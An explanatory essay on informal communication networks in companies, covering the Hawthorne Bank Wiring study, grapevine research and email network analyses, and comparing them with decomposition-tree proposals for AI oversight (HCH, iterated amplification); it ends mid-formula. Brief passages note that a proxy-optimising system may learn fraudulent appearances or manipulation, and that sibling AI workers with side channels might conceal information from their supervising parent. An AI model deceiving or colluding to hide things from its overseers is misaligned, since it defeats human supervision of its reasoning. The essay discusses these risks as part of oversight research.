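# Informal communication networks in organizations, and what decomposition trees lose without them

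## What are a formal hierarchy, an informal network and a decomposition tree?

An informal communication network is the pattern of who talks to, advises or trusts whom inside an organization, regardless of the official chart. Management researchers and sociologists have studied such networks for decades and have repeatedly observed that people get much of their work done by bypassing the official reporting lines. For example, an engineer with a question about costs might ask someone in accounts directly, without either of their managers hearing of it.

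A decomposition tree is a way of solving a hard problem in parts. A worker at the top breaks the problem into subquestions, gives each one to a worker below, and combines their answers. The workers below may do the same with their own subquestions. The worker who asks is the parent, the worker who answers is the child, and two workers with the same parent are siblings. Some AI safety researchers would like AI reasoning to take this form because a person can judge each small step. In the strict version, a worker may exchange messages only with its parent and children. Such a tree resembles a company in which everybody communicates only along the lines of the organization chart. What, if anything, does it lose by forbidding the sideways talk that employees rely on every day?

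### Charts, and the links that are not on them

The formal hierarchy of an organization is its official reporting structure, which companies draw as an organization chart where each person has one superior. Graph theorists call the shape an out-tree or arborescence. Everett and Krackhardt (2011), in *A second look at Krackhardt's graph theoretical dimensions of informal organizations*, define it as a set of *n* people with *n* − 1 one-way links in which one person, the root, can reach everybody else by following the links downward. They also prove that a network has this shape exactly when four things hold. Everyone connects to everyone else, at least indirectly. Nobody sits both above and below the same person. There are no spare links, so cutting any one of them splits the organization in two. And every pair has a closest common superior: trace the two routes down from the root, and it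 is the last person who lies on both. (For a boss and her own subordinate, that person is the boss.)

A reporting link has a direction, but communication between the two people usually goes both ways. Everett and Krackhardt therefore treat the chart as a minimum, a set of pairs who can be expected to communicate. They add that communication may well depart from the lines of management, and that many would say it usually does.

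The informal network is what people add to that minimum. Krackhardt and Hanson (1993), in *Informal Networks*, a *Harvard Business Review* article for managers, distinguish three maps of it. The advice network shows whom people depend on to solve problems and supply technical information. The trust network shows who shares delicate political information and who backs whom in a crisis. The communication network shows who regularly talks about work. Krackhardt and Hanson draw the maps from questionnaires ("Whom do you go to for help or advice at least once a week?") and advise managers to discount any tie that only one of the two people reports. They argue that much of a company's real work happens despite the formal organization, and that the informal one takes over when something unexpected comes up. This is their judgment from long experience with such companies, illustrated with cases under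 fictional names. They did not measure how much of the work goes through each organization.

A lateral link connects two people, neither of whom is the other's superior. It can be formal. The textbook chapter *Informal Communication Networks* divides formal communication into downward, upward and horizontal, so a standing committee of two departments creates links that are both lateral and formal.

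In a decomposition tree, a side channel is any path by which two workers exchange information without passing it through their common parent or ancestor. A direct message between siblings is a side channel, and so is a file that both can read and write. A note that the parent copies from one child's answer into the other child's question is not. In computer security, the term instead refers to a leak through by-products such as timing.

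### Factored cognition

Decomposition trees are based on factored cognition, the idea of solving a hard problem by splitting it into small tasks, each done by a worker who sees only that task. The research organisation Ought built a project around this idea, and its *Factored Cognition* opens with a thought experiment about the questions you could answer in 15 minutes with a computer. You could look things up and weigh considerations, but you could not learn an unfamiliar branch of physics. The thought experiment then lets you delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. They are as able and motivated as you are and also have 15 minutes each, but they run so fast that you see their answers immediately. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. In the next step, each copy has 100 copies of its own, which adds 10,000 more. Nobody knows which problems would remain out of reach however many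 steps were added, and Ought set up the project to explore that.

Tasks given to real people do not stay small on their own. In a progress report, Ought (2018) described software that gave each workspace a time budget, which a worker could use or pass along to a subquestion. The software also limited how many characters could enter or leave the workspace. Both limits push people to break up the work, because someone who can't read a long brief or write a long answer has to delegate.

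The safety motive for decomposition comes from the difficulty of evaluating some tasks. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) note in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* that training a system on a task requires some way to evaluate how well it does. A program can count wins in Go, but no single person can take in enough to judge economic policy or the security of a large computer network, and the consequences may take years to appear. Developers can use a substitute that is easy to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a system that optimises hard for it may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate the users. If decomposition splits the task into pieces that a person can judge, her judgment can shape the result without her having to understand all of it. Christiano and Amodei called this indirect supervision when they announced the method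 for OpenAI.

In a later tutorial, also titled *Factored Cognition*, Ought drew a related contrast between two ways of building AI systems. Developers of an outcome-based system optimise it end to end and supervise only the final results. Developers of a process-based system use a breakdown of the task that people can understand, and they supervise the steps of reasoning. To do this, they use the transcript, the full record of the questions, messages and answers in a run.

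All of this assumes that hard problems can be broken into smaller ones in the required way. Christiano and colleagues say the key assumption of their method is that a human can coordinate several copies of a model to do better than one copy alone.

### HCH and iterated amplification

In 2016 Christiano named an idealised tree of this kind HCH, a deliberately recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

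1. A person receives a question. She also has a machine that answers questions.
2. If she can answer unaided, she does. Otherwise she writes a smaller question and puts it to the machine.
3. The machine returns exactly the answer that she would have given to the smaller question, had she received it with the same machine at her side.
4. Answering the smaller question may therefore involve a still smaller one, on the same terms, and so on down to questions that are easy enough to answer outright.
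5. The answers travel back up. At each level the copy who asked combines what she receives, and the person at the top writes the final answer.

Unrolled, HCH is a tree of copies of one person. The tree produces an answer only if the questions get smaller on the way down. If every copy forwards its question unchanged, the tree never ends and no one does any work. No real machine imitates a person perfectly, so HCH is a target for real systems to approximate. Christiano offered it as a precise way to define a person's considered judgment. In the weak form, a copy answers once and disappears. In the strong form, the asker can consult the same copy again, and messages can contain pointers, which are references to data or agents that a copy can pass on without opening.

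Iterated amplification is a training method that aims at something like such a tree without building all of it. A human answers questions with the help of several copies of a model, the developers train the model to give the answers the assisted human gave, and the human starts again with copies of the improved model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a human answering a question with access to the model M. The basic version, imitative amplification, repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M). In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Alex Zhu compares each round to two steps forward, when the model gains a human and many helpers, and one step back, when the newly trained model falls short of that team. He also warns that Christiano's plan relies on more than imitation, including inspecting how the model reasons.

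Christiano and colleagues ran small experiments in 2018 on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network. A hand-written program replaced the human who splits the questions. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained directly on correct answers, and it needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while direct training used tens of millions of solved examples. Christiano and colleagues say these results do not show whether people can decompose interesting tasks in the real world.

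Two details of the design matter for the comparison with organizations. First, questions that the model processes in parallel cannot influence one another, because its designers thought such questions should be independent, as siblings in a strict tree must be. Only the asker, who poses the subquestions one after another, sees several answers together. Second, the tree is used only in training. The finished model answers in one go and may have learned to treat the problem as a whole, so the limits of a tree apply more directly to the model's teacher, and to systems that run as trees, than to the trained model.

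### A tree of thirteen workers

Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. The worker at the top might ask which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what could go wrong with each. Suppose the three workers who receive these questions, called the top worker's children, each ask three more. One grandchild under "usefulness" forecasts how many people will ride, and one under "cost" estimates maintenance costs.

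The tree has 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 workers. Every worker except the root has one parent, so there are 12 links. The 13 workers form 13 × 12 / 2 = 78 pairs, so 66 pairs have no direct link. Twelve of those 66 are pairs of siblings, with three among the root's children and three in each group of grandchildren. All 78 pairs can be grouped by the number of links between the two workers.

| Steps apart | Workers in between | Which pairs | Number of pairs |
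|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | parent and child | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | siblings; the root and a grandchild | 21 |
| 3 | 2 | a child of the root and a grandchild under another child | 18 |
| 4 | 3 | grandchildren under different parents | 27 |

The ridership forecaster and the maintenance estimator are in the bottom row. If the forecaster finds that one design will carry twice as many passengers, the news has to pass up through the worker on usefulness to the root, then down through the worker on cost to the estimator. That is four steps through three intermediaries, each of whom is busy with a different question and has to pass the fact on. A lateral link between the forecaster and the estimator would make it one step. For 48 of the 78 pairs in the tree, the only route runs through the root.

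Larger trees are sparser. A tree of *n* workers uses *n* − 1 of its *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links, a share of 2/*n*, which is about 15% for 13 workers. Ought imagines a questioner with 100 assistants, each of whom has 100 more. That tree has 10,101 workers, and its 10,100 links are about 0.02% of some 51 million possible pairs. Whatever the tree's size, the longest route between two workers is twice the number of layers below the root, so it is four steps in both trees.

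Many designs fall between a strict tree and a network where everyone is linked to everyone else, and Krackhardt's measures give a way to place them. On his scale for spare links, a network scores 1 if it has none and 0 if it has as many as possible. Linking every pair of siblings in the thirteen-worker tree would add 12 of the 66 possible spare links and lower the score from 1 to about 0.82.

### Employees and copies

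Employees have memories and private interests, whereas the workers in a decomposition tree may be identical copies that each see one task. Research on companies applies to trees only where these two differences don't matter.

Employees know whom to ask because they remember past dealings with colleagues. Krackhardt and Hanson describe informal ties as forming whenever colleagues communicate and settling over time into surprisingly stable networks. A worker in weak HCH has no such history, because it exists only to answer one question. It never learns that a worker in another branch has a fact it could use. Permission to talk to other branches would not be enough, since it still wouldn't know whom to ask. The workers are also identical copies with the same background knowledge, so none starts out knowing more about tax law than the others, and one can only tell another what it found in its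 own task.

Private interests explain much of the need for a trust network, since people confide in colleagues who will not use what they hear against them. They also explain why informal networks can block communication and stir up opposition to change, as Krackhardt and Hanson report. Christiano and colleagues expect none of this among copies of a model, because developers train every copy only to solve the problem it receives, so nobody has to manage incentives, politics or conflicting preferences. They add that, unlike a human team, the copies can work one after another when a task is hard to do in parallel, and that they need not collaborate efficiently, since ten copies that do 10% better than one still provide a useful training signal. However, the absence of politics is an assumption about the results of training, and experiments on puzzles with a hand-written program in place of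 the human could not test it.

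## How was the informal organization discovered?

Employers suspected long before any research that workers settle things among themselves. Frederick Taylor, the engineer behind scientific management, complained in 1911 that workmen deliberately kept their employers ignorant of how fast a job could go. Later, at the Hawthorne Works, a Western Electric factory near Chicago, researchers watched one group of men for about half a year and recorded who helped, played with and quarrelled with whom, and how much each man actually produced.

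### From the lighting tests to the Bank Wiring room

Hawthorne employed roughly 35,000 people and made telephone equipment for AT&T. Geoffroy (2019), in *Is there a Hawthorne effect?*, counts six experiments in five departments there between 1924 and 1933. Engineers first tested whether better lighting raised output. Researchers then varied rest breaks, hours and pay for small groups of women who assembled relays, the switches in a telephone exchange. In 1928 the company brought in academic consultants, most prominently Elton Mayo of Harvard. These experiments gave rise to the "Hawthorne effect", the idea that people work harder because someone is studying them.

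The company also interviewed thousands of employees about their jobs. Some interviews suggested that groups of workers were holding down their own pace, so the researchers decided to watch such a group at work. Roethlisberger, a Harvard professor, and Dickson, a Western Electric manager, reported what the researchers saw in *Management and the Worker* (1939).

The Bank Wiring Observation Room ran from November 1931 to May 1932. It held fourteen men: nine wiremen, three soldermen and two inspectors. They built banks of terminals for telephone switches. Each wireman connected terminals, each solderman soldered the connections for three wiremen, and an inspector tested the result. The inspectors belonged to a different department and answered to different superiors. One researcher observed the men in the room, and another interviewed them elsewhere.

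Two cliques formed, one at the front of the room and one at the back. Some men belonged to neither, and the observer could not place everyone. The wiremen at the front made equipment called connectors and considered their job slightly better than that of the men at the back, who made selectors. The front clique included an inspector and a solderman as well as wiremen, so it crossed both the division of labour and the departmental boundary.

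Researchers still use the observer's notes as network data. The documentation of classicnets' *bank_room* (2022), a data set for the programming language R, lists separate tables for games, arguments, friendships, antagonisms, help and job trades. Help ties run from the helper to the man he helped, and trade ties run from the man who asked for a trade to the man who accepted. The tables record what the men did in front of an observer, whereas most later network surveys ask people to report their own ties.

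### A day's work

The company paid the men by group piecework, so each man's earnings rose with the output of the whole department. Managers expected the men to urge slower colleagues on, but the group put pressure on the fast ones instead. According to Talking About Organizations' *Management & the Worker*, a podcast episode about the book, the men had a shared idea of an appropriate "day's work" that nobody was supposed to exceed. For a man on connectors it was two finished units, or about 6,600 connections, which was about 10% below the company's standard of 7,312. Many men worked hard in the morning and eased off in the afternoon once they could see they would reach it.

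They enforced it mostly with ridicule. A man who turned out too much was a "rate buster" or a "speed king", and one who turned out too little was a "chiseler", because he lived off the others' piecework earnings. A "squealer" was someone who told a supervisor anything that could hurt a colleague. The men also played a game called "binging", in which one man hit another hard on the upper arm and the other could hit back once. It also served as a punishment for working too fast.

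Ability did not explain which wiremen produced most. The slowest had the highest score in the room on an intelligence test and the third highest on a test of finger dexterity. Clique membership fitted the differences in output better than ability did.

The men also smoothed the output they reported, keeping back some of a good day's work to cover a slow day, and they claimed allowances for avoidable delays. The researchers could see this by comparing the reports with their own count of the finished work. The group chief, the men's immediate supervisor, knew much of it too. He was supposed to control the figures, but he let the wiremen report their own output and usually took their side. His superiors saw steady production and had no reason to ask questions. Roethlisberger and Dickson observe that a supervisor can usually see whether his men have carried out an order, while "there was nothing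 to force information upward".

The men said they held back because the company would cut the piece rate, raise the standard or lay somebody off if they produced more. Roethlisberger and Dickson found that none of them had experienced any of this at Hawthorne, and concluded that the restriction served mainly to protect the group from outside interference. That conclusion seems hasty, because the country was in the Depression and layoffs at the plant ended the research in 1932. Even a man who had never lost a job could expect that working faster would use up the remaining work sooner.

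### Trading jobs and helping out

The group that hid its capacity also organised some of the work. Company rules did not allow a wireman and a solderman to swap jobs, but the men often did so when one of them wanted a change. Nearly all the requests came from wiremen. The sociologist George Homans, who reanalysed the study of the room in *The Human Group* (1950), took this as a sign that wiremen ranked higher than soldermen. The men also helped one another with their wiring when someone fell behind. The company discouraged this too, but almost everyone took part, and the men helped members of the other clique more freely than they played games or formed friendships with them.

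These were small arrangements between two people who could both see the problem. Asking the foreman and waiting for his answer would have taken longer than the favour itself. The observations don't show how much output the company gained from these arrangements, because there was no comparable room where the men kept to the rules.

If siblings in a decomposition tree were allowed to talk, they could therefore give each other quick local help. They might also conceal things from their supervisor, depending partly on what made concealment work here. The men sat together for months and could remember who had broken the norm and punish him. A worker in weak HCH can do neither, but workers who all already wanted to hide something from their supervisor might not need punishment to do it.

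### How much of the Hawthorne story survives?

The lighting experiments are the most famous part of the story and the weakest. Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, found the data from these experiments, which most historians believed lost, in archives in Milwaukee and Boston. Textbooks had claimed that output rose with every change in the light, even when the room got darker. The records show no such pattern. The engineers always changed the lights on a Sunday, and output jumped the next day, but it jumped just as much on Mondays when they had left the lights alone. During the second round of tests, output also rose in two rooms that were no longer in the experiment.

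Levitt and List did find hints of a subtler effect. In one of their statistical models, output was 3–4% higher during the experiments than before they began. Output also responded more to the experimenters' changes in artificial light than to natural changes in daylight.

In 1967, Alex Carey criticized the next stage, the experiments with small groups of women, in the *American Sociological Review*. He pointed out that the researchers had replaced two uncooperative women in the first relay group of five with faster workers, and that output rose sharply afterwards. He argued that pay and discipline explained the results at least as well as friendly supervision. Jones (1990), in *Worker Interdependence and Output*, rejected the view that external factors were enough to explain the variation in output in those data, and argued that the workers' influence on one another also played a role.

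These criticisms do not undermine what the observer recorded in the Bank Wiring room. Levitt and List's data come from women in other departments and end in 1927. Carey disputed claims about what caused output to rise, and nobody claimed that it rose in the Bank Wiring room. The observer's presence might have distorted the men's behaviour, but men who knew they were being watched would probably have broken fewer rules.

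The Bank Wiring study covered only fourteen men in one factory during the worst years of the Depression, and it had no second room to compare them with. It shows that a small group can set a production norm and conceal it from management for months, but not how common this is.

### Barnard's case that informal organization comes first

Chester Barnard's *The Functions of the Executive* appeared in 1938, a year before the full Hawthorne report. Barnard was president of New Jersey Bell, a telephone company in the same AT&T group as Western Electric, and wrote from his experience as a manager. Theilmann (2022), in *The Functions of the Executive by Chester Irving Barnard*, credits Barnard with recognising that informal dynamics can strongly affect employees' behaviour, but finds the book too inclined to explain everything in terms of function.

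Barnard defined a formal organization as a system of consciously coordinated activities. It needs people who can communicate, are willing to contribute and share a purpose. Informal organization was his term for all the personal contact between people that has no conscious joint purpose. It includes chance meetings, friendships and hostilities, and the habits and attitudes that grow out of them.

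He argues that some informal association must exist before anyone can found a formal organization, because people cannot adopt a common purpose until they have had some contact with one another. The formal organization then brings people together in new ways, creating more informal organization that it comes to depend on. On this view, a company that stamped out all personal contact among its staff would soon stop working.

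Barnard gives informal organization three functions inside a formal one. It helps people communicate, and it keeps the organization together by sustaining their willingness to serve and their acceptance of authority. It also protects their self-respect and sense of independent choice, because nobody gives them orders in informal dealings.

He is most specific about communication among executives. Some things, such as a suspicion about a colleague or a half-formed suggestion, are hard to send through official channels because somebody then has to decide what to do about them, and a superior may lose face. Sending them all officially would also overload the channels. In informal conversation, a manager can mention a suspicion without forcing anybody to act on it.

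Barnard offers no data for these claims, and some of them apply only to people. Copies of a model in a decomposition tree presumably have no dignity to protect, and they get their common purpose from the question at the root, without prior contact. His argument about overload still applies, because a parent has to read everything its children send, including remarks that matter only to a sibling.

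### The grapevine

In a 1953 *Harvard Business Review* article, the management professor Keith Davis described how he tried to trace informal news from person to person at a leather goods manufacturer with 67 managers. He picked a piece of news and asked each manager whether they knew it and, if so, when, where, how and from whom they had first heard it. He could then reconstruct the whole route by linking each person to their source.

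The textbook chapter *Informal Communication Networks* lists the four patterns that Davis distinguished in how news spreads. In a single-strand chain, each person tells one other. In a gossip chain, one person tells everybody. In a probability chain, people pass the news on at random. In a cluster chain, a person tells a few chosen others, and some of those tell a few more. Davis found that the cluster chain was by far the most common, so a small number of people did most of the passing on and the rest only listened. When one manager planned to resign, 81% of the executives knew about it, but only 11% had told anyone else.

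The accuracy figure that textbooks usually quote comes from Davis's later work. *Informal Communication Networks* cites a 1969 publication of his for the claim that informal messages are 75 to 95 percent accurate, and describes the remaining errors as a serious problem for organizations. The figure is hard to use because it doesn't show whether the errors affect the details that matter. For example, a rumour about a resignation can be right about everything except who is leaving. Without an equivalent figure for memos and briefings, a manager also can't use it to judge whether the grapevine distorts news more than official channels do.

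Davis's method traces real messages, but it depends on people remembering where they heard something, and the 1953 study covers the managers of a single firm. Formal and informal communication in this company tended to be active or quiet at the same time, contrary to the common belief that gossip fills the gap when management keeps quiet. Managers who received official news talked about it, and when little came through official channels, they had little to pass on informally.

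## How far do advice and trust networks depart from the organization chart?

Davis tracked individual pieces of news as they passed among one firm's managers. To find out whom people rely on from week to week, researchers ask everyone in a group the same questions, map the answers and compare the map with the organization chart.

### Drawing the map

Besides the question about weekly help and advice, Krackhardt and Hanson suggest asking whom an employee would recruit to support an unpopular proposal, and whose job the employee could step into after one day of training. They recommend trying the questions on a small group first, because employees find questions about friendships intrusive in some companies but not in others. People also need to trust that their immediate colleagues won't see their answers.

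Some employees claim to talk to the whole department every day for fear of offending anyone they leave out, so managers have to discount ties that only one person reports. A computer program then draws the confirmed ties, placing people with many ties in central positions.

Each kind of question maps a different network, so someone can be central in the advice network and almost alone in the trust network. The maps also leave out anyone who did not receive the questionnaire. Krackhardt and Hanson describe a bank manager who decided a loan officer was expendable because the trust map showed him as isolated. The officer had a close relationship with the bank's largest client, which no survey of the bank's staff could have revealed.

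### A task force that got stuck

Krackhardt and Hanson's main example is a Californian computer company, whose founder and chief executive they call David Leers. Its field design group, which designed and installed customers' systems, brought in the most revenue, but Leers wanted to put more money into the other divisions. To win support, he formed a task force with members from every division and chose Tom Harris, an eight-year veteran from field design, to lead it. Within two months the members were deadlocked, each pushing their own division's agenda.

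The maps suggested a reason. Many employees went to Harris for technical advice, but he had only one link in the trust network. His expertise let him do his ordinary work quickly. But to lead the task force he had to persuade people to give up entrenched positions, and they did not trust him to take their ideas seriously or look out for their interests. Leers kept Harris and appointed Bill Benson as co-leader. Benson was central in the trust network and already worked well with Harris. Within three weeks people were talking more openly, and over the next two months the group made significant progress.

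The maps also showed that hardly anyone trusted Jim Calder, a senior vice-president. Leers had put him in charge of field design because his colleagues respected him as the division's most accomplished technician, but Calder regularly told people they were stupid. When Leers drew the trust network as he imagined it, he put Calder near the centre. Calder's own drawing of his group showed almost no trust between anybody, missing the ties that did exist. Leers moved him to a small team for specialised projects and promoted John Fleming, who was central in the trust network and influential in the advice network. According to Krackhardt and Hanson, the group's performance improved significantly over the next quarter.

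They consider Leers's mistake typical. Managers can often draw the links of the five or six people closest to them, but are usually wrong about everyone else. Senior managers tend to assume that people who work together formally will eventually get along, and that others trust the same people they do.

Krackhardt and Hanson chose these consulting cases to illustrate their method. The task force might have recovered with any second leader, or with more time, and there was no similar group without a second leader to compare it with.

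For *Assessing the Political Landscape* (1990), Krackhardt asked the employees of a small entrepreneurial firm to describe their colleagues' ties as well as their own, then compared each person's description with the actual network. Colleagues rated the people who saw the advice network most accurately as more powerful, even after he controlled for formal rank and position in the network. Accuracy about friendships made no such difference. Kilduff and Krackhardt (2010) returned to the question in *Effects of Network Accuracy on Individuals' Perceived Power*, having argued earlier in the same book that people's perceptions of networks are systematically biased. The direction of cause is uncertain, because colleagues may confide more in powerful people, who would then see the network more clearly.

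Leers's mistake is impossible in a strict decomposition tree. Each child is tied only to its parent and its own children, so the chart and the actual network are identical.

### More talk or better talk?

The managers of a large East Coast bank learned from a survey that customers were unhappy with the information they received about its services. They assumed staff needed to talk more, and ordered branch managers in a memo to increase communication within and between branches. Krackhardt and Hanson report a study of the communication networks in 24 branches. Branches where people at all levels talked in both directions were 70% more profitable than those where communication between superiors and staff went only one way, but the most profitable branches did not have more ties than the others.

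They compare two branches in the same city. In the first, many tellers said they talked to their supervisor about work every day. She agreed that they talked to her, but said she communicated with only about half of them. Information the tellers needed went up to her and did not come back down, and they complained that she was cold and remote. In the second branch, most ties were mutual, and the tellers felt better informed and more satisfied.

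The 70% is a correlation across a small number of branches in one bank. Krackhardt and Hanson do not say how many branches were of each kind, or whether they allowed for differences in location or customers. A good supervisor could produce both open conversation and profit, and staff may find it easier to talk in a branch that is doing well. Krackhardt and Hanson's doubt about the value of simply communicating more has some support. *Experienced teammates increase productivity in remote work*, a study of a fully remote company in Japan, found that employees produced substantially more when their teammates had been at the company for longer, especially if the employees themselves were new. It found no comparable gain from a higher volume of communication. One explanation is that experienced teammates know who knows what and can tell newcomers whom to ask.

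In weak HCH, a parent sends a child one question and the child returns one answer. A child that finds the question unclear cannot ask what it means, just as the tellers could not get an answer from their supervisor.

### Hallway contact

Some informal ties depend largely on where people sit. Thomas Allen studied engineers in research laboratories and reported in *Managing the Flow of Technology* (1977) that the chance of two engineers regularly discussing their work drops steeply over the first few tens of metres between their desks, then levels off at a low value. This relationship is now known as the Allen curve.

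Kleinbaum, Stuart and Tushman (2013), in *Discretion Within Constraint*, draw on Allen to explain why idle conversation can matter for work. A chat over coffee maintains a relationship that either person can use later when they need information.

Email and video calls have made distant colleagues much easier to reach since Allen's work, but people apparently still write most to the colleagues they can also meet. In the email records of a large American technology company that Kleinbaum and colleagues call BigCo, two people in the same office building exchanged about 5.5 times as many emails as an otherwise similar pair 100 miles apart, and 8.6 times as many as a pair separated by the average distance of 1,026 miles. This is evidence against the hypothesis, mentioned in *Spatial proximity matters*, that such technologies cancel the value of being close.

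Longqi Yang, David Holtz and colleagues studied Microsoft's move to remote work in 2020 by analysing the emails, calendars, messages, calls and working hours of more than 61,000 of its US employees from December 2019 to June 2020. Holtz (2021) reports that the collaboration network became more static and siloed, with more communication through email and instant messages. The share of collaboration time that employees spent with contacts in other groups fell by about 25% relative to its earlier level, according to the summary quoted in Roberto (2021). The working week grew by around 10% (World Economic Forum, *Microsoft has found we’re working longer and collaborating less during COVID-19*, 2021), so shorter hours do not explain the drop.

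About three quarters of the cross-group share remained when people no longer shared a building, at least for a few months in which they could still draw on old acquaintances. Yang and colleagues attribute the change to remote work, although the pandemic disrupted much else at the same time. They did not measure whether the lost contact made anyone's work worse.

Companies have deliberately tried to replace hallway contact, with mixed results. *Governing relational opportunity in hybrid work*, a research review, concludes that formal schemes to encourage informal interaction do not automatically restore useful exchanges. It also cites evidence that remote employees may know who has the knowledge they need but lack the confidence to approach that person.

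### Does email follow the chart?

Popular accounts disagree about how much the chart matters. *Six Myths About Informal Networks*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article, claims that formal reporting structures now have "a much diminished role" in how people accomplish important work. CBS News' *New Research*, about an earlier paper by Kleinbaum, Stuart and Tushman, said the corporate silo was as impenetrable as ever.

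Kleinbaum and colleagues obtained the email records, without the content, of 30,328 BigCo employees for the last four months of 2006. They excluded messages with more than four recipients and analysed a representative subset of 15,240 people, who form about 116 million possible pairs. Fewer than 0.5% of those pairs exchanged any email, and the pairs who did were much more likely to be close in the formal structure.

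| What the two people share | Share of pairs who emailed | Share of pairs who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Business unit | 59% | 17% |
| Job function, such as sales or finance | 61% | 32% |
| Office building | 14% | 1% |

Kleinbaum and colleagues estimated the effect of each factor with the others held constant. Sharing a business unit multiplied the number of emails by 6.2, and sharing a job function multiplied it by 2.1. People with the same specialism within a function wrote to each other 6.8 times as often as people in different functions.

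Kleinbaum and colleagues also measured employees' tendency to write to colleagues of the same gender. Pairs of the same gender exchanged 24% more email than mixed pairs. The difference came from pairs of women, who exchanged 62% more, while pairs of men showed no significant effect. The tendency was stronger between people in the same unit, function or building. They conclude that the formal structure determines who is available to talk to, and that employees choose among those people partly by affinity. At BigCo, affinity had a small influence compared with the business unit.

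However, 41% of the pairs who emailed were in different business units. Some of them may have been using another formal channel, because BigCo gave everyone a job function that cut across business units, partly to encourage this kind of contact. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Communication (and Coordination?) in a Modern, Complex Organization* (Kleinbaum, Stuart and Tushman, 2008), found that women, mid- to high-level executives and people in sales, marketing and general management were the most likely to write across boundaries.

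The correlation does not show that the chart causes people to talk, because companies usually put people in the same unit when their work requires them to communicate. As Allen wrote, "The real goal of formal organization is the structuring of communication patterns". If managers do this well, email will follow the chart even if nobody consults it.

### Shortcuts at Microsoft

Business units are a coarse measure because each contains many layers of managers. Josephs, Peng and Crawford (2022), in *Communication network dynamics in a large organizational hierarchy*, compared Microsoft's email in May 2019 with its full reporting tree. They divided the company into 88 teams averaging 2,237 members, each made up of an executive two steps below the chief executive and everybody under that person.

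In the average team, 9.1% of pairs exchanged at least one email that month, compared with 0.2% between teams. Yet 87 of the 88 teams had more links to outsiders than among their own members. A member of an average team has about 87 times as many colleagues outside it as inside, so even a rate about 45 times lower produces more links. When Josephs and colleagues counted emails instead of links, 21 teams sent more email internally than externally.

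Email between two employees became much rarer as their distance in the reporting tree grew, but people at opposite ends of the hierarchy wrote to each other more than a smooth decline would predict. In NC State's *Teams Forge Communication Shortcuts Across Large Organizations to Keep Information Flowing*, Josephs describes shortcuts that let mid-level and lower employees communicate across the company faster than they could by going up and down the chain. The researchers could not remove mass mailings, so an executive's announcement to thousands of people looks the same in the data as thousands of personal contacts. Only about 31% of the one-way links had a reply in the other direction.

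Broadcasts complicate more recent evidence too. Horta Ribeiro, Shapiro and Suri (2025), in *The Effects of Enterprise Social Media on Communication Networks*, studied 99 companies that suddenly adopted Engage, Microsoft's internal social network. They compared companies that had just adopted it with companies that did so later. Over the following 20 weeks, the number of distinct pairs in contact across email, chat and Engage rose by 12.4%. Nearly all the growth came from messages to many people at once. One-to-one contact rose by 1.6%, which was not statistically significant. Engage therefore seems to have widened the circle of people whom employees hear from, with little effect on whom they write to directly. (Microsoft sells Engage, and all three researchers worked for Microsoft at the time of the study.)

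Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also examined Microsoft's own staff between June 2022 and January 2023. Pairs of employees at the same level who were in contact by chat were on average 8.7 steps apart in the reporting tree, compared with 10.5 for email and 11.6 for Engage. Two people with the same boss are only two steps apart, so many of these pairs had no common superior for several levels up. However, the averages include group messages, and most pairs of employees in such a large company are far apart anyway.

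Rank was only weakly correlated with influence. The researchers scored employees' influence by how many people read their messages and how influential those readers were. In email, this score had a correlation of only 0.27 with the number of people below an employee in the hierarchy, and 72% of the top 5% by influence had no subordinates. Some of them may be people like Harris, whom others consult for their knowledge, but the records don't show why anyone read a message.

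### How much is bypass?

How far these networks depart from the organization chart depends on what counts as following it. If it means staying close to one's own part of the chart, most evidence suggests that the chart has a strong influence. At both BigCo and Microsoft, people were far more likely to write to any given colleague nearby in the structure than to one elsewhere.

Companies do not come close to a strict decomposition tree, in which people communicate only along reporting lines. The Microsoft reporting tree that Josephs and colleagues used has 196,832 people and so 196,831 reporting lines, or 393,662 if each direction counts separately. The company's email network for one month has 24.6 million one-way links. Even if every boss and direct subordinate had written to each other that month, they would account for at most 1.6% of the links.

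Mass mailings inflate the 24.6 million, but Josephs and colleagues used a stricter count to draw the network. They kept only pairs who wrote to each other and exchanged at least 30 emails in the month, which left 762,936 links among 185,276 people. Those people can have at most 185,275 reporting lines between them, or 370,550 if each is counted in both directions, which is less than 49% of the links. So at least half of these heavy two-way email links at Microsoft connected people who were not boss and direct subordinate.

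Those links are not necessarily informal, since a project or a shared job function can require them. Email records also don't distinguish requests for advice from routine notifications, and they don't measure trust, which is what Leers misjudged most about his company. But because people email most often with those close to them in the hierarchy, much of this traffic probably runs between near neighbours, including colleagues with the same boss. A company that enforced a strict tree would therefore lose much ordinary conversation within teams, as well as the shortcuts between distant departments.

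## What happens when one person is the only link between two groups?

Some shortcuts between distant departments depend on a single employee. If only one person in a department writes to anyone in another, that person is a broker, the only connection between the two groups. Brokers often benefit from this position, but the people they connect may not.

The sociologist Ronald Burt calls the gap between two groups that seldom talk a structural hole, and Burt's *Structural Holes* (1992) was the first full statement of his theory. People in the same group tend to hear the same news and hold similar opinions, so a contact inside one's own group mostly repeats what the others have already said. Aral and Van Alstyne (2011), in *The Diversity Bandwidth Trade off*, reason in the same way that new information should come from contacts on the far side of a hole. (The trade-off in their title is between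 the variety of a person's contacts and how much information passes along each tie.)

Burt (2004), in *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, lists four things a broker can do, from the simplest to the hardest. A broker can tell each group about the other's interests and difficulties, carry a working practice from one group to the other, notice a useful analogy between groups that seem to have nothing in common, or combine ideas from both. Burt also argues that even if news eventually reaches everyone, people who hear it early or control where it goes next have an advantage.

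### Burt's constraint formula

Burt measures a person's opportunities for brokerage with a score called constraint. It is low for someone with many contacts who don't talk to one another. The constraint that a contact *j* places on a person *i* is

c_ij = (p_ij + Σ_q p_iq p_qj)²

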